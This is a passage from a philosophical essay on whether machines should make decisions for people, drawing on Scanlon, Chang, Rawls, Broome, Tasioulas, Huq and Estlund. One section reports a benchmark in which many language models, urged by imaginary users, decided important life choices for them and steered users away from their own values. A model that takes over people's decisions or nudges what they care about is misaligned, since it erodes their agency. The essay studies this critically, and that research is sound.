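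Having a choice can also be bad for a person. If a friend and a stranger apply for the same job, Scanlon might prefer that someone else decide, so that the result need not reflect how he weighs merit against loyalty. He also cites William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which an SS doctor at Auschwitz makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. Scanlon thinks it would have been better for her if her captor had chosen, because the result could not seem to show that she loved one child more. The same kind of reason that favours choosing a present oneself can therefore favour leaving a decision to someone else, or to a machine, even when the result would be no better.

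People also disagree about how much a particular choice is worth. Scanlon regards the freedom to drive without a seat belt as trivial, while others resent even a buzzer that reminds them to put one on.

### Hard choices and the small-improvement argument

Scanlon's reasons can apply even when one option is clearly the best, but the philosopher Ruth Chang describes a role for choosing that arises only when no option clearly is. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) defines a hard choice as one in which each of two options is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall.

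Lena has to decide whether to train as a lawyer or as a graphic designer. Law would give her more security, and design would be more exciting. After a lot of thought, neither career seems better to her. It would be natural to conclude that they are equally good and that she may as well toss a coin. Chang uses the small-improvement argument to show that this can be a mistake:

1. For Lena, law is neither better nor worse than design.
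2. Law with a slightly higher salary is better than law without it.
3. Law with the higher salary is still not better than design.
4. If law and design were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than design. The better-paid law career is better than law but not better than design, so law and design are not equally good.
5. Law is therefore not better than design, not worse than it and not equally good.

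No pair of scores fits these judgments. If neither career is better, they should get the same score, say 50. But if the higher salary raises law to 51, law is now better than design, which contradicts the third step.

One explanation is that the careers can't be compared at all. Chang rejects this because people seem able to choose rationally between careers, and it is unclear what could guide them if the options were incomparable. Joseph Raz thinks people can still choose rationally between incomparable options. If a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can make it rational to take it. Chang replies that if wanting the pear is relevant, we should already have counted it when comparing the two.

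Chang's own explanation is that two options can be "on a par", a fourth way to compare besides better, worse and equal. Such options are similar in overall value but differ greatly in kind. Two essays might both deserve a B, one because it is original but poorly developed and the other because it is well written but says little that is new. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, but being on a par does not work this way. Well-paid law can be on a par with design, and design with ordinary law, even though well-paid law is better than ordinary law.

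### Whether hard choices are only ties or ignorance

A sceptic can say that Lena doesn't know enough. Perhaps law is worth 52 to her and design 50, or the other way round, but her estimates could be off by ten points in either direction. A raise worth one point would not help her tell which is better, so she would go on wrongly thinking that neither is. Or perhaps the careers are tied at 50, and the raise makes law better by too little for her to notice. In both cases the small-improvement argument fails because one of its first three steps is false, even though Lena has good reason to believe all three.

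Chang answers with a case where there seems to be nothing left to find out. You taste a slice of apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and neither tastes better to you. Someone adds whipped cream to the pie, then more cream and some cinnamon if needed, until it definitely tastes better than it did. You still might not find it tastier than the sorbet. Chang argues that your difficulty isn't a lack of information, since you are the authority on what tastes better to you right now. The same could be true of a more serious comparison, such as whether a week of severe pain would be worse for you than a year of moderate headaches.

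The sceptic could reply that people are better at comparing one pie with another than at comparing pie with sorbet. The extra cream might be enough to notice between two pies but too little to decide between pie and sorbet. This reply requires a fact about which dessert tastes better to you that you can't detect by tasting them, which is hard to believe. Such facts are plausible for careers, though, because Lena has tried neither career and can't be sure how she will feel about them at fifty.

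Chang argues that decisions like this require only enough confidence for what is at stake, not knowledge. If you are fairly sure you turned off the kitchen lights, you can continue on your way to work, but you would need to be much surer that you hadn't left your baby in a hot car. Chang thinks that people can sometimes be confident enough that neither of two important options is better and that they aren't equal, though she accepts that this is harder when more is at stake. The small-improvement argument is therefore more secure for desserts than for careers.

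The dispute affects what a machine could do for Lena. If one career is better and she merely doesn't know which, a program with records of thousands of similar people in both careers might be able to identify it. If the careers are on a par, more information about them won't settle her choice.

### What a machine would leave undone

Chang thinks Lena can settle the choice by committing herself. Most reasons come from facts that don't depend on her will, such as lawyers' higher pay. Chang holds that when those reasons are on a par, Lena can create a new one by committing to something that one option offers. If she commits to the excitement of design, she may have most reason to become a designer. Someone else in exactly her position could commit to security and have most reason to become a lawyer. Chang compares this to committing to a person one loves, which changes what one has reason to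 do without requiring a promise or anyone else's recognition.

Lena could also drift. She might study law because it is the easiest path or because it will please her parents, without committing to any of the things that make law worth choosing. Chang doesn't consider this irrational, since Lena's other reasons don't count against law. But Chang thinks people make themselves who they are partly through their commitments, and someone who drifts misses a chance to do that.

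Suppose a program picks law for Lena, and she enrols because it did. In a second case, she picks law by committing herself to a secure life, and she ends up with the same job and salary and is equally content. On Chang's account, her commitment in the second case gives her a reason to be a lawyer rather than a designer, which she lacks in the first. The program could not have given her that reason, even if it knew everything about both careers, because only Lena can commit herself.

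But nothing stops the first Lena from committing herself to law once she is there. Couples in arranged marriages often commit themselves to each other after the wedding, and Chang doesn't say that a commitment must be made at a particular moment or that it must last. So letting the program choose deprives Lena of a commitment only until she makes one. She would lose more if a program settled every hard choice before she noticed it. She could still commit herself to whatever she had, but she would get little practice at deciding what to stand for.

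A critic may also doubt that anyone can create a reason by willing it. Perhaps committing to security is only deciding on law and sticking with it. Chang limits the power to cases in which other reasons are on a par, so nobody can create a reason to commit murder by committing to it. This limit makes the power less alarming but doesn't prove that it exists. Even if the power doesn't exist, the two Lenas might still differ in representative value, since only one of them has a career that reflects her own decision.

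Chang's *Human in the Loop!* accepts that machines will make more and more of our choices, and proposes that designers build them to recognise hard choices and bring in a person at that point. A machine may flip a coin if it is merely uncertain or if its options are incomparable. When the options are on a par, how they compare never makes it permissible to flip a coin, though an outside reason, such as saving time, could.

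This would leave people with many more decisions than Moor's exception for basic values would. It might leave them with too many, because Chang thinks that choosing a hairstyle or a toaster can be hard in the same sense, and few people want to define themselves through such choices. Saving time is a legitimate outside reason, so Lena could reasonably let a machine choose her toaster while choosing her career herself. She would then have to decide which hard choices are worth her attention, and a machine might not have that information unless she provided it.

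### Experiments on paying for control

People seem willing to pay to make their own decisions, but experimenters can't easily tell whether they value the choice itself or simply expect to decide better.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) tested whether people would give up money to control their own earnings. Participants could bet on themselves answering a quiz question correctly or on a partner answering a different question correctly. They separately estimated how likely each bet was to pay off. Someone who cared only about money and thought they had a 60% chance, against 70% for their partner, would bet on the partner. Based on their estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions if they had cared only about money. They actually did so in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings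 from the bets to stay in control.

Overconfidence can't explain that gap, because the 56.4% already accounts for any exaggerated belief in one's own chances. An earlier version of the paper, from 2012, instead compared participants with people who had accurate beliefs and cared only about money. Participants chose to control their own payoff 20% more often than such people would have. Overconfidence explained part of this difference, and only the remaining 34% of it had to come from a taste for control. The method relies on honest answers. If some participants modestly understated their chances but bet on what they really thought, they would seem to want control more than they did.

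In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) let one player keep the right to make a decision or hand it to a second player, whose effort would affect the chance of success. The first player stated the lowest effort at which they would hand it over, so nobody had to guess how well the other person would decide. The second player chose an effort without knowing this minimum, so the first player had no reason to misstate it. At that minimum, keeping the decision and handing it over should have been equally attractive to the first player.

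Bartling and his colleagues then turned the two options into ordinary lotteries, with the same prizes and chances but no decision attached, and asked the same player how much certain money each was worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player has a 60% chance of winning £10 by keeping control and will give it up only for at least a 75% chance. The player then values the plain 60% lottery at £5.50 and the plain 75% lottery at £7. If the player cared only about the money, the two values would be the same. The £1.50 difference is what control was worth to them. Dislike of risk doesn't explain the difference, because both values already take it into account. Most participants valued the right to decide beyond what it could earn them.

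Neither method shows why people want control. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira and colleagues tested three motives in France and Japan: independence from other people, power and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country. Someone who wanted independence from other people might not mind a machine deciding for them, but someone who wants to rely on themselves would lose that whether a person or a machine decided.

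People may also choose for themselves because they want the result to be their own doing. *Don't patronize me!*, which reports an experiment on this wish, suggests that it could explain why people refuse to use algorithms that predict far better than they do unless they can adjust the predictions slightly. A small adjustment makes the prediction partly theirs, even though it rarely makes it much more accurate.

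Even a strong preference for control wouldn't prove that control has moral value, because people want many things that nobody owes them. If the experimenters had removed the option to bet on oneself, many participants would have been disappointed, but it isn't obvious that the experimenters would have wronged them. An instrumentalist can also accept every figure and treat control as one more thing that people enjoy, worth 8% to 15% of the winnings and no more.

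A person's unwillingness to pay for control also doesn't show that they have no reason to choose for themselves. A man who would happily let his brother make every decision in his life might pay nothing to keep control, yet still have reason to make some of those decisions himself. Scanlon and Chang both try to explain what such reasons are. The experiments show that many people act as if they had them, even when only a quiz question and a few pounds are at stake and the choice expresses very little about their lives. They can't show how much anyone would give up to choose their own career.

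### Whether AI assistants leave the choice to the user

If people have reason to make their important choices themselves, it matters what an AI assistant does when someone asks it to decide. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 language models. In each of 500 tests, an imaginary user asked the model to make an important decision, such as whether to quit a job, and said they would act on the answer. Early versions were too easy because the models consistently left the decision to the user, so the researchers made each user give reasons why the model should decide, such as being under stress.

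OpenAI's o3, a language model, marked the replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost some for each fault. On average the models earned 38.7% of the points. Anthropic's models averaged 60.7%, Meta's 30.3%, xAI's 21.4% and OpenAI's 21.2%. Models from the same company could differ widely, with o3 scoring 48.8% and GPT-4.1 scoring 3.5%. A typical reply expressed reservations about making the decision but ended by recommending one. o3's high score doesn't seem to come from favouring itself, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave very similar marks on these tests. The marks also agreed fairly well with those of paid participants recruited through the website Prolific.

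All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and they differ so much that it is risky to guess how later ones would do. It is also debatable whether a high score is always good. Sturgeon and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the decision to the user. A model that has read one message knows too little to decide well, and a user who follows its answer is less fully the source of their own action. The first reason would no longer apply if the model knew everything relevant, so only the second concerns the value of choosing for oneself.

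The second reason is also weaker in some cases than in others, but the benchmark treats all the users alike. If a user's job is ruining their health and they have a better offer, the model does all it should by recommending that they take it. If the two jobs are on a par, Chang would want the model to explain what each one offers and let the user commit. A user who is exhausted may have the kind of reason Scanlon describes for not wanting a choice at all, and insisting that they decide could be as disrespectful as deciding for them.

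Another part of the benchmark tested whether models respect a user's values. The imaginary users had very odd values, such as caring about numbers that read the same backwards, and had to choose between those values and an ordinary benefit such as money. Meta's models scored highest, at 56.2%, and Anthropic's scored lowest, at 23.3%, because Anthropic's more often steered users towards the ordinary benefit. An assistant can therefore leave a decision to the user and still influence what the user cares about when making it. By Scanlon's standard, the user could lose a good deal from this influence, since a choice has representative value only if it reflects the chooser's own tastes and judgment.

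Many newer systems carry out tasks as well as giving advice. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, working paper, updated July 2026) describes systems that receive a goal and work out the steps themselves. The passenger in a driverless taxi names the destination, and the car does the rest. People still set most of the goals, but a system may make choices that they care about making themselves. If Lena asked such a system to arrange a secure and interesting career for her, the goal would be her own, but the system might enrol her in law school as a step towards it.

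## What people affected by a decision are owed

Lena could object to a program that chose her career, because the choice was hers to make. The woman whose disability claim the office refused can't make that objection, since nobody thinks claimants should rule on their own claims. If she has a complaint about a machine that correctly refused her claim, it must be that those who make decisions about others owe them certain treatment even when the result is right.

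### Rawls's three kinds of procedure

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) distinguishes three ways a procedure can be related to a just result. In one, which he calls perfect procedural justice, we know what a fair result is before we use the procedure, and the procedure is sure to produce it. Suppose several people want to share a cake equally, and one of them cuts it and takes the last piece. If the cutter can cut evenly and wants as much cake as possible, the slices will be equal, because the others would leave the smallest one.

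A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It has an independent standard, that the court should convict defendants if and only if they committed the crime, but no set of rules can guarantee this. A court may convict an innocent person even though everyone followed the rules and nobody was at fault.

Gambling is Rawls's example of pure procedural justice, in which there is no independent standard for a fair result, and a fair procedure makes any result fair. Suppose four friends bring £20 each to a card game and bet at fair odds, and one of them goes home with £70. That is fair if they all agreed to play and nobody cheated. Fair bets could have produced any division of the £80, so a division is fair only if they actually play and it results from the game. If this friend had instead taken £50 from the others' coats, the fact that he might have won it would not make that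 fair.

Each person ends up with the same amount of money on both evenings, and only the process makes one result fair and the other theft. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter can explain the rule against theft by its generally good effects, but will find it harder to say what was wrong with a theft that nobody ever noticed.

The benefit claim is more like the trial, because the rule about walking fifty metres settles who should get the money before anyone decides. The refusal is therefore the right result with or without a hearing. The housing lottery is closer to the card game, because the applicants are in equal need and only the draw makes it fair for one of them to get the flat while the others get nothing. A machine could run that draw as well as a person, as long as the draw really took place.

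### Diamond's coin

Lotteries are a problem for anyone who judges a decision by the total welfare it can be expected to produce. The economist John Harsanyi defended such a view in the 1950s, and Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that it leaves out fairness. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug that would give either of two patients, Ada or Ben, 1 unit of welfare. The doctor can give it to Ada or toss a fair coin. Both options have the same expected total welfare, but only the coin toss gives Ben a chance of receiving the drug.

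Give it to Ada: 1 + 0 = 1

Toss the coin: ½ × (1 + 0) + ½ × (0 + 1) = 1

Expected total welfare is the same with or without the coin toss, so on Harsanyi's view the two options are equally good. But the coin toss seems fairer because it gives Ben a chance, raising his expected welfare from 0 to ½.

Harsanyi's defenders can argue that the doctor gains nothing by tossing a coin instead of simply giving Ada the drug. If the coin lands heads, Ada gets the drug, just as she would have without the toss. If it lands tails, Ben gets the drug instead, which is no better and no worse. To maintain that the toss is better, Diamond has to deny that an option must be better in at least one possible case to be better overall.

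That denial has an awkward consequence, which the economist Mark Machina illustrated with a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than just give the treat to Abigail. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then reminds his mother that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another toss. If only the chances from now on matter, she should agree, and keep agreeing every time Abigail wins. The sensible answer is that Benjamin has already had his chance, but this answer treats "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" as different from "Abigail gets the treat".

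John Broome and others use that difference to defend Harsanyi. They argue that if the doctor treats Ben unfairly by giving Ada the drug without tossing a coin, that unfairness is part of the outcome. If it counts as −0.2, giving Ada the drug directly scores 0.8, while tossing the coin still scores 1. Tossing the coin is then better even if it lands heads and Ada gets the drug, because nobody has treated Ben unfairly. This is the same move as consequentializing, and by itself it doesn't explain why giving the drug directly to Ada is unfair.

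### Broome's account of fairness

Broome does have an explanation. As Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, summarises it, fairness requires satisfying people's claims to a good in proportion to how strong the claims are. If there are eight tablets and Ada's claim is three times as strong as Ben's, she should get six and he should get two. Nobody can divide a kidney like this, so fairness requires a lottery in which Ada has a 75% chance and Ben has 25%. The chance is a substitute for the share that Ben can't have. (It may be hard to say whether Ada's claim is three times as strong or only twice, and a lottery needs exact numbers.)

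On Broome's account, fairness is only about how people fare compared with each other. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his remark that candidates with equal claims have been treated with perfect fairness even if none of them gets anything. A hospital could therefore be perfectly fair to two patients with equal claims to a kidney by throwing it away, so fairness can't be all that matters.

Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, accepts this and applies it to a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that the only fair way to decide is to toss a coin, which gives all six people the same chance. But he thinks you should save the five without tossing it, because the coin would save only three people on average, and the two extra lives outweigh the unfairness. Broome therefore believes that how a decision is made can matter in itself, but that a better outcome can matter more.

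Broome's account explains Diamond's coin, but if the benefit office owes the woman a hearing, it must be for another reason. She can walk two hundred metres, so she has no claim to the benefit, and fairness between claimants doesn't entitle her to a share of it or a chance of getting it.

### A hearing, reasons and respect

In 1974 the legal theorist Robert Summers complained that lawyers judged legal procedures almost entirely by their results. He argued that a procedure can also be good because of what he called process values, which include participation, rationality, privacy and humane treatment. Metikoš and van Domselaar explain in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025) that, on this view, ignoring such values can harm a person even when the decision is accurate. Jerry Mashaw, who wrote about American welfare agencies in the 1980s, similarly asked how a procedure affects the self-respect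 of the people who go through it.

Two other theories that Metikoš and van Domselaar describe tie procedures to results. Richard Posner thought courts should minimise the combined cost of mistakes and of running the procedure. Suppose a hearing costs £60, and one hearing in fifty prevents a mistake that would cost society £2,000. A hearing then saves £40 on average, less than it costs, so by Posner's reasoning the office should stop holding them. Ronald Dworkin rejected this kind of trade-off. He thought a person whom the law favours has a right to win even if society loses by it, and that a wrong decision does them a moral harm on top of any distress. But he didn't think people have a right to the most accurate procedure possible. On his view, the woman could complain if the office had run a greater risk of wronging her than it ran with other people, but not just because nobody listened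 to her.

Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, gives a reason for listening to her anyway. He contrasts applying a rule to a person with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. A house has no point of view, so an inspector only needs to examine it thoroughly before condemning it. The woman has her own view of what she can do and of what the rule means, and an office that never asks for it treats her as if she had none.

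A hearing doesn't have this value if it is only for show. Suppose one official typed the refusal before she arrived and would have sent it whatever she said, while another would have changed the decision if she had shown that the medical report belonged to somebody else. She has nothing like that to show, so either official would send her the same letter, but only the second let the decision depend on what she had to say. A sceptic can reply that we value this openness because it prevents mistakes in other cases, and that probably explains most of its importance. It would still be odd to tell her that pretending to listen for half an hour, as the first official did, was just as good.

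A claim to reasons is separate from a claim to a hearing, because the office could hear her properly and then send a one-word refusal. If the office explains the refusal, she can check it against the rule, see what the office made of her argument and apply again if her walking gets worse. The explanation also treats her as someone to whom the office must justify itself, and it could do that even if she never acted on it.

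The official might also listen and explain while sneering at her. Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie emphasise how officials treat people during a procedure. According to Metikoš and van Domselaar, Meyerson and Mackenzie start from the fact that people depend on one another, and that their sense of their own worth comes partly from how others, including courts and government offices, treat them. Waldron starts from the idea that people are free and rational agents. The difference matters for a claimant who reads badly or is frightened of officials. The office may have given her every opportunity to respond to its reasons, but on Meyerson and Mackenzie's approach it should also make sure that she is able to.

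An official who sneers at a claimant insults them, even if the claimant is too thick-skinned to be bothered. This suggests that respect matters for more than the good result of protecting people's self-worth.

### Treating like cases alike

Consistency is the process value that machines seem best placed to provide. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variation in people's judgments. One of their examples, which Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, discusses, is the US asylum system. Applications went to judges at random, yet one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. A program that always gave the same answer to the same facts would put an end to this, although it might consistently give the wrong answer. (Language models can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so not every machine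 has this advantage.)

Most of the asylum judges' inconsistency presumably involved mistakes, but Tasioulas also considers inconsistency without any mistake. Suppose the law allows a sentence of three to five years for a crime, and two people who did exactly the same thing get three years and five. Either sentence would be acceptable on its own. People disagree about whether the prisoner who got five years has a complaint. If he does, it is that the court treated him more harshly than the other prisoner, and a machine could have avoided this by giving them both four years.

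Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022), in *Proceed with Caution*, agree that a just procedure must treat like cases alike, but doubt that machines can identify which cases are alike. They imagine an American mortgage company whose program accurately predicts which applicants will default. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she couldn't find affordable childcare. A couple also apply, and they live in a district with poor schools and a polluting road, where banks refused to lend for decades. Another applicant is just as likely to default but has suffered no such injustice. The program gives all of them the same answer because it compares only their credit risk.

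Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think this wrongs the mother and the couple, because the program doesn't account for a morally relevant difference between them and the other applicant. More accurate predictions wouldn't help. Injustice affects both the program's inputs, such as an applicant's address, and the applicant's real chance of repaying, so a program can predict very well without accounting for the injustice. They conclude that people have to deliberate about which cases are really similar, and should gather more information before relying on an uncertain prediction.

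One reply is that the company did treat like cases alike, since a lender needs to know who will repay. The mother may be a victim of injustice, but perhaps the injustice lies in how society distributes childcare and jobs, not in how the company read her application. Either way, the problem isn't limited to machines. A loan officer who looked only at credit risk would give her the same answer, and designers could write a program that takes the reasons for her career gaps into account. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want them to do this. If their argument is right, people must think hard about what makes two applicants alike, but once they have, it is less clear why a person must also decide each application.

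### Replacing judges

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, has proposed that a machine could in principle replace human judges if a panel of experts finds its written opinions at least as persuasive as the judges'. In his view, it doesn't matter whether the machine follows the law in reaching its decisions, as long as the decisions fit the law.

Tasioulas objects that this leaves out part of what the law owes people. When a government announces its rules in advance and then applies them, people can take the rules into account when deciding what to do. Tasioulas thinks this respects their ability to weigh reasons and act on them, but does so incompletely if the court reaches its decision in a way that has nothing to do with the rules. A system called Lex Machina apparently predicts the results of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do. It uses data about more than 100,000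 past cases, such as who the judges and law firms were and how much money was at stake. If a court used it to decide cases, the decisions wouldn't come from applying patent law to the inventions, even if every decision were legally correct.

A second program could write a legal justification for each decision a machine makes. Tasioulas calls such justifications fool's gold if they played no part in producing the decision. Suppose the benefit office's machine refuses the woman because few people on her street qualify, and the second program writes that her medical report shows she can walk two hundred metres. Even if she proves that the report is wrong, she will not have challenged the real reason for the refusal.

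Human judges can also give reasons that aren't their real ones. Metikoš and van Domselaar report an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that we shouldn't hold machines to a higher standard. Nobody scans a judge's brain to check whether the judge was in a bad mood. People argue with the reasons the judge gives, and perhaps plausible reasons from a machine would let them take part in the same way. Metikoš and van Domselaar also warn that a system that profiles people by ethnicity could come with explanations that leave out ethnicity, and that people might trust the system more because of them.

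The comparison with judges is partly fair, but a judge's stated reasons usually constrain the judge. If an appeal court rejects them, the judge can't simply reissue the same ruling with a different explanation. A machine could meet this standard if its decision changed whenever someone refuted the reasons for it. Some simpler programs let people see exactly which facts produced a decision. These programs can be less accurate than more complicated ones, in which case the office has to choose between fewer mistakes and better explanations.

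Tasioulas has two further objections that would apply even if the machine gave its real reasons. First, people can value having a judge who takes personal responsibility for the ruling, even when they think it is wrong. A machine's designers are responsible less directly, because they answer for the system as a whole. Second, a trial involves an exchange between people who can all understand the law and choose to follow it. Tasioulas compares this to a passage in Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. The doctor who treats slaves prescribes by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries off to the next patient. The doctor who treats free citizens asks about the illness, learns from the patient, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Most of us would want the second doctor even if both cured the same fever equally fast.

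The comparison may be too generous to judges. A magistrate with sixty cases to hear in a morning is much more like the slaves' doctor, and a chatbot that patiently answered a defendant's questions might seem more like the other doctor. Tasioulas replies that human courts could at least live up to the ideal, which gives people something to hope for. That is a reason to improve the courts, but it offers little to a defendant whose case will be over in four minutes. Tasioulas doesn't claim that the objections settle whether to use machines, and thinks that large enough gains in consistency or speed might sometimes justify using them.

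### A judge who could be in the dock

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson gave a different argument for human judges in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They expected machines to become better than people at many decisions, and wanted a defence of human judgment that would still hold when that happened. They argued that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. A judge who sends a thief to prison could one day stand trial for theft, and so can think "that could have been me". A machine does not meet this requirement, because it cannot be sent to prison.

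The argument fits juries very well, since jurors are ordinary citizens who will go back to living under the same laws, but it fits some judges badly. An immigration judge who is a citizen will never face deportation, and a judge of seventy can no longer be tried in a youth court. If it is enough that these judges could have been in the other person's position had their lives gone differently, then the argument really requires them to be able to imagine being in that position, which some people with lives very similar to the defendant's cannot do.

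Another reply is that the people who adopt a machine could be subject to its decisions. If a town's residents vote to let a program set all parking fines, including their own, each of them has to consider what it would be like to receive one. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that voting for a rule isn't the same as judging a person, which seems right when a case calls for much judgment. But when a rule leaves almost nothing to judge, as with a parking fine or a fifty-metre test, the residents have already done most of what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require of a judge.

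### Whether a machine's decision violates dignity

The concern in *Proceed with Caution* was that a machine might overlook something about a person. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that something would be missing even if the machine overlooked nothing and human experts agreed with its decision. When a court sentences someone to life in prison, or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, a person should make the decision, understand what it means for this particular life, and feel its weight. Susienka bases this on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which we owe people simply because they are moral agents. A machine can't recognise a defendant as an equal, and an official who just reads out its decision hasn't taken responsibility for it.

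Susienka argues in part that machines judge people by statistics. She writes that probability tells us nothing about any individual case, and that people deserve a judgment about themselves, not a report on others who resemble them. This goes too far. If 90% of patients with a certain scan have a tumour, a doctor who sees that scan has learned something important about the patient. Human judges also rely on what usually happens, as when they assume that a man with six burglary convictions is likely to burgle again. And a machine may be able to consider far more detail about a person's life than a busy judge can.

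The idea that someone should feel the weight of the decision is harder to answer. Suppose one judge lies awake over a life sentence and another passes the same sentence without a thought, and both are right. The prisoner could reasonably prefer the first judge, partly because a judge who worries makes fewer mistakes, but also because people can want what happens to them to matter to whoever decides it. Many human decisions fall short of this demanding standard, though. An official who refuses two hundred benefit claims a day can't lie awake over each one. Susienka's argument concerns only decisions with very high stakes, and she thinks the public should work out together which ones those are.

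Critics of autonomous weapons have made a similar argument about killing. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued that a machine treats the people it kills as mere targets. Someone facing a machine cannot hope that it will look at them and decide not to shoot, as a human soldier might.

An artillery shell fired from twenty kilometres away doesn't give anyone that hope either, yet few people think artillery violates the dignity of the soldiers it kills in a way that rifles don't. The argument applies better where a human decision-maker would have been close enough to see the person. Even then, the victim's loss is partly the loss of a chance of a different outcome. If the soldier would have fired anyway, the victim lost only a chance that would have come to nothing, much as Ben does when the doctor tosses a coin and it lands heads. Anyone who thinks the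 coin was worth tossing has a reason to think this chance was worth having too. But that reason doesn't favour people over machines in general, since engineers might build a weapon that held its fire whenever a merciful soldier would have.

### Huq on a right to a human decision

If people had a moral claim to a human decision, that might be a reason to give them a legal right to one. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined the possible grounds for such a right and found none of them sufficient. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sets out his argument. Huq thinks that human decisions are more accurate or less biased only in some circumstances, and that a machine's faults may be easier to find and correct than a person's. A defendant with no legal training may also find a criminal court as hard to understand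 as an algorithm.

Huq also points out that governments often give no reasons for important decisions, such as when police officers stop people in the street, the US Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, or legislatures pass laws. This shows that the law doesn't always require reasons, but people may still have a moral claim to them. Someone the police have stopped five times this year without explanation may well think they are owed one.

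Huq's reply to the dignity argument is stronger. In a welfare office, a powerful stranger may judge a claimant in a few minutes, hear about her most embarrassing problems and perhaps take a dislike to her. A machine doesn't judge her in that way, so its decision may be better for her dignity than a human one. A woman who can't reach the toilet in time might much prefer typing that into a form to telling an official. Huq suspects that people want human contact partly because they are used to it, and that our children may see this wish as little more than a matter of taste.

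Being embarrassed in front of an official and being insulted by a machine's decision are different complaints, and one person could have both. Huq has shown that people don't always receive more dignified treatment when a human decides, which is enough to defeat a universal right to a human decision. Some claimants could still have good reason to want a person to decide their case, and an office could let each of them choose.

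Huq thinks that if an algorithm is faulty, the government owes people a better algorithm, not a person to check its work. He prefers a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", one whose design takes account of due process, privacy and equality. He makes an exception for choices about fundamental values, which machines may not be able to make as well as people can. This exception is close to the limit Moor set, though Huq's reason is that machines might choose badly.

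### What a machine could give the claimant

A different machine could satisfy more of the woman's claims than the one that simply processed her form. Suppose it interviews her, asks what the medical report left out, and would change its decision if she gave it good evidence. It then tells her the facts and the rule that actually produced the refusal. If she challenges them, it considers her challenge and passes the case to a separate system that can overturn the decision. It treats everyone in her position the same way, without insulting them. She can affect the decision and dispute it, which many human offices don't allow.

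Whether she has had a hearing depends on what a hearing is for. If it is meant to make the decision respond to what she says, the machine has given her one. If it is meant to ensure that someone understands her situation from her side, the machine has given her one only if it understands, and Véliz would say that it can't because it has never felt anything. Suppose the interview took place by telephone and she believed she was speaking to a person. If she found out later, she might feel that nobody had listened to her, although everything she said had counted towards the decision. If she never found out, she would be like Rosa's neighbour, who took comfort in the robot's cookies because he believed somebody had thought of him.

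The machine can't satisfy some claims, however well it explains its decisions. It can't be a fellow citizen who lives under the same law, and unless it can care about what happens to the woman it refuses, it can't feel how serious the refusal is. These claims seem weak in her case, because the rule leaves little to judge and an official in a hurry wouldn't have felt much either. They are stronger for the prisoner facing a life sentence, who may want to hear the sentence from a person who has thought about what it will do to him. But if he is innocent and the machine is less likely to convict him, he would have good reason to choose the machine.

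## Authority to decide and responsibility for the decision

An office could hear every claimant, explain every refusal and never make a mistake, and still have no right to decide. Suppose a retired doctor intercepts the woman's disability claim before it reaches the benefit office. He listens to her for half an hour, applies the fifty-metre rule correctly and sends her, on copied letterhead, the same refusal the office would have sent. He has treated her as well as any official could, but most people would say the decision wasn't his to make.

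The doctor lacks legitimacy, the right to decide for others, which is different from deciding well. A machine could lack it too, no matter how accurate and considerate it was.

### Knowing best and being in charge

The doctor might defend himself by saying he knows more about walking than anyone in the office. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls this reasoning the expert/boss fallacy. He accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but thinks this doesn't settle who should rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows far more than the patient, yet gets the right to operate mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its right to rule must come from something else, and it is tempting to say it comes from expertise.

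Estlund uses an example about religion to reject the view that knowing best gives people a right to rule. Suppose one religion is true and its followers therefore know which laws are best. On this view, they could rule everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt their religion. Estlund thinks that a justification for ruling people has to be acceptable to all of them, except those whose objections carry no weight, such as people who believe that their own race should rule the others. Someone who is mistaken about religion can still have an objection that carries weight.

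In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund made the same argument against giving economists extra votes. Even if economists know best, he argued, some reasonable citizens could doubt it. The economist Bryan Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us".

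A machine with an excellent record would be a harder test of Estlund's argument than an economist is, because reasonable people can doubt an economist. If a machine had applied the fifty-metre rule for ten years without a proven mistake, it might come to seem as hard to doubt as a pocket calculator. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, offer an example that doesn't depend on anyone doubting the expert. You are a superb investor, and your friend spends impulsively and likes risky bets. Your friend might admit that you would manage their money better, but you still have no right to manage it unless they ask you to.

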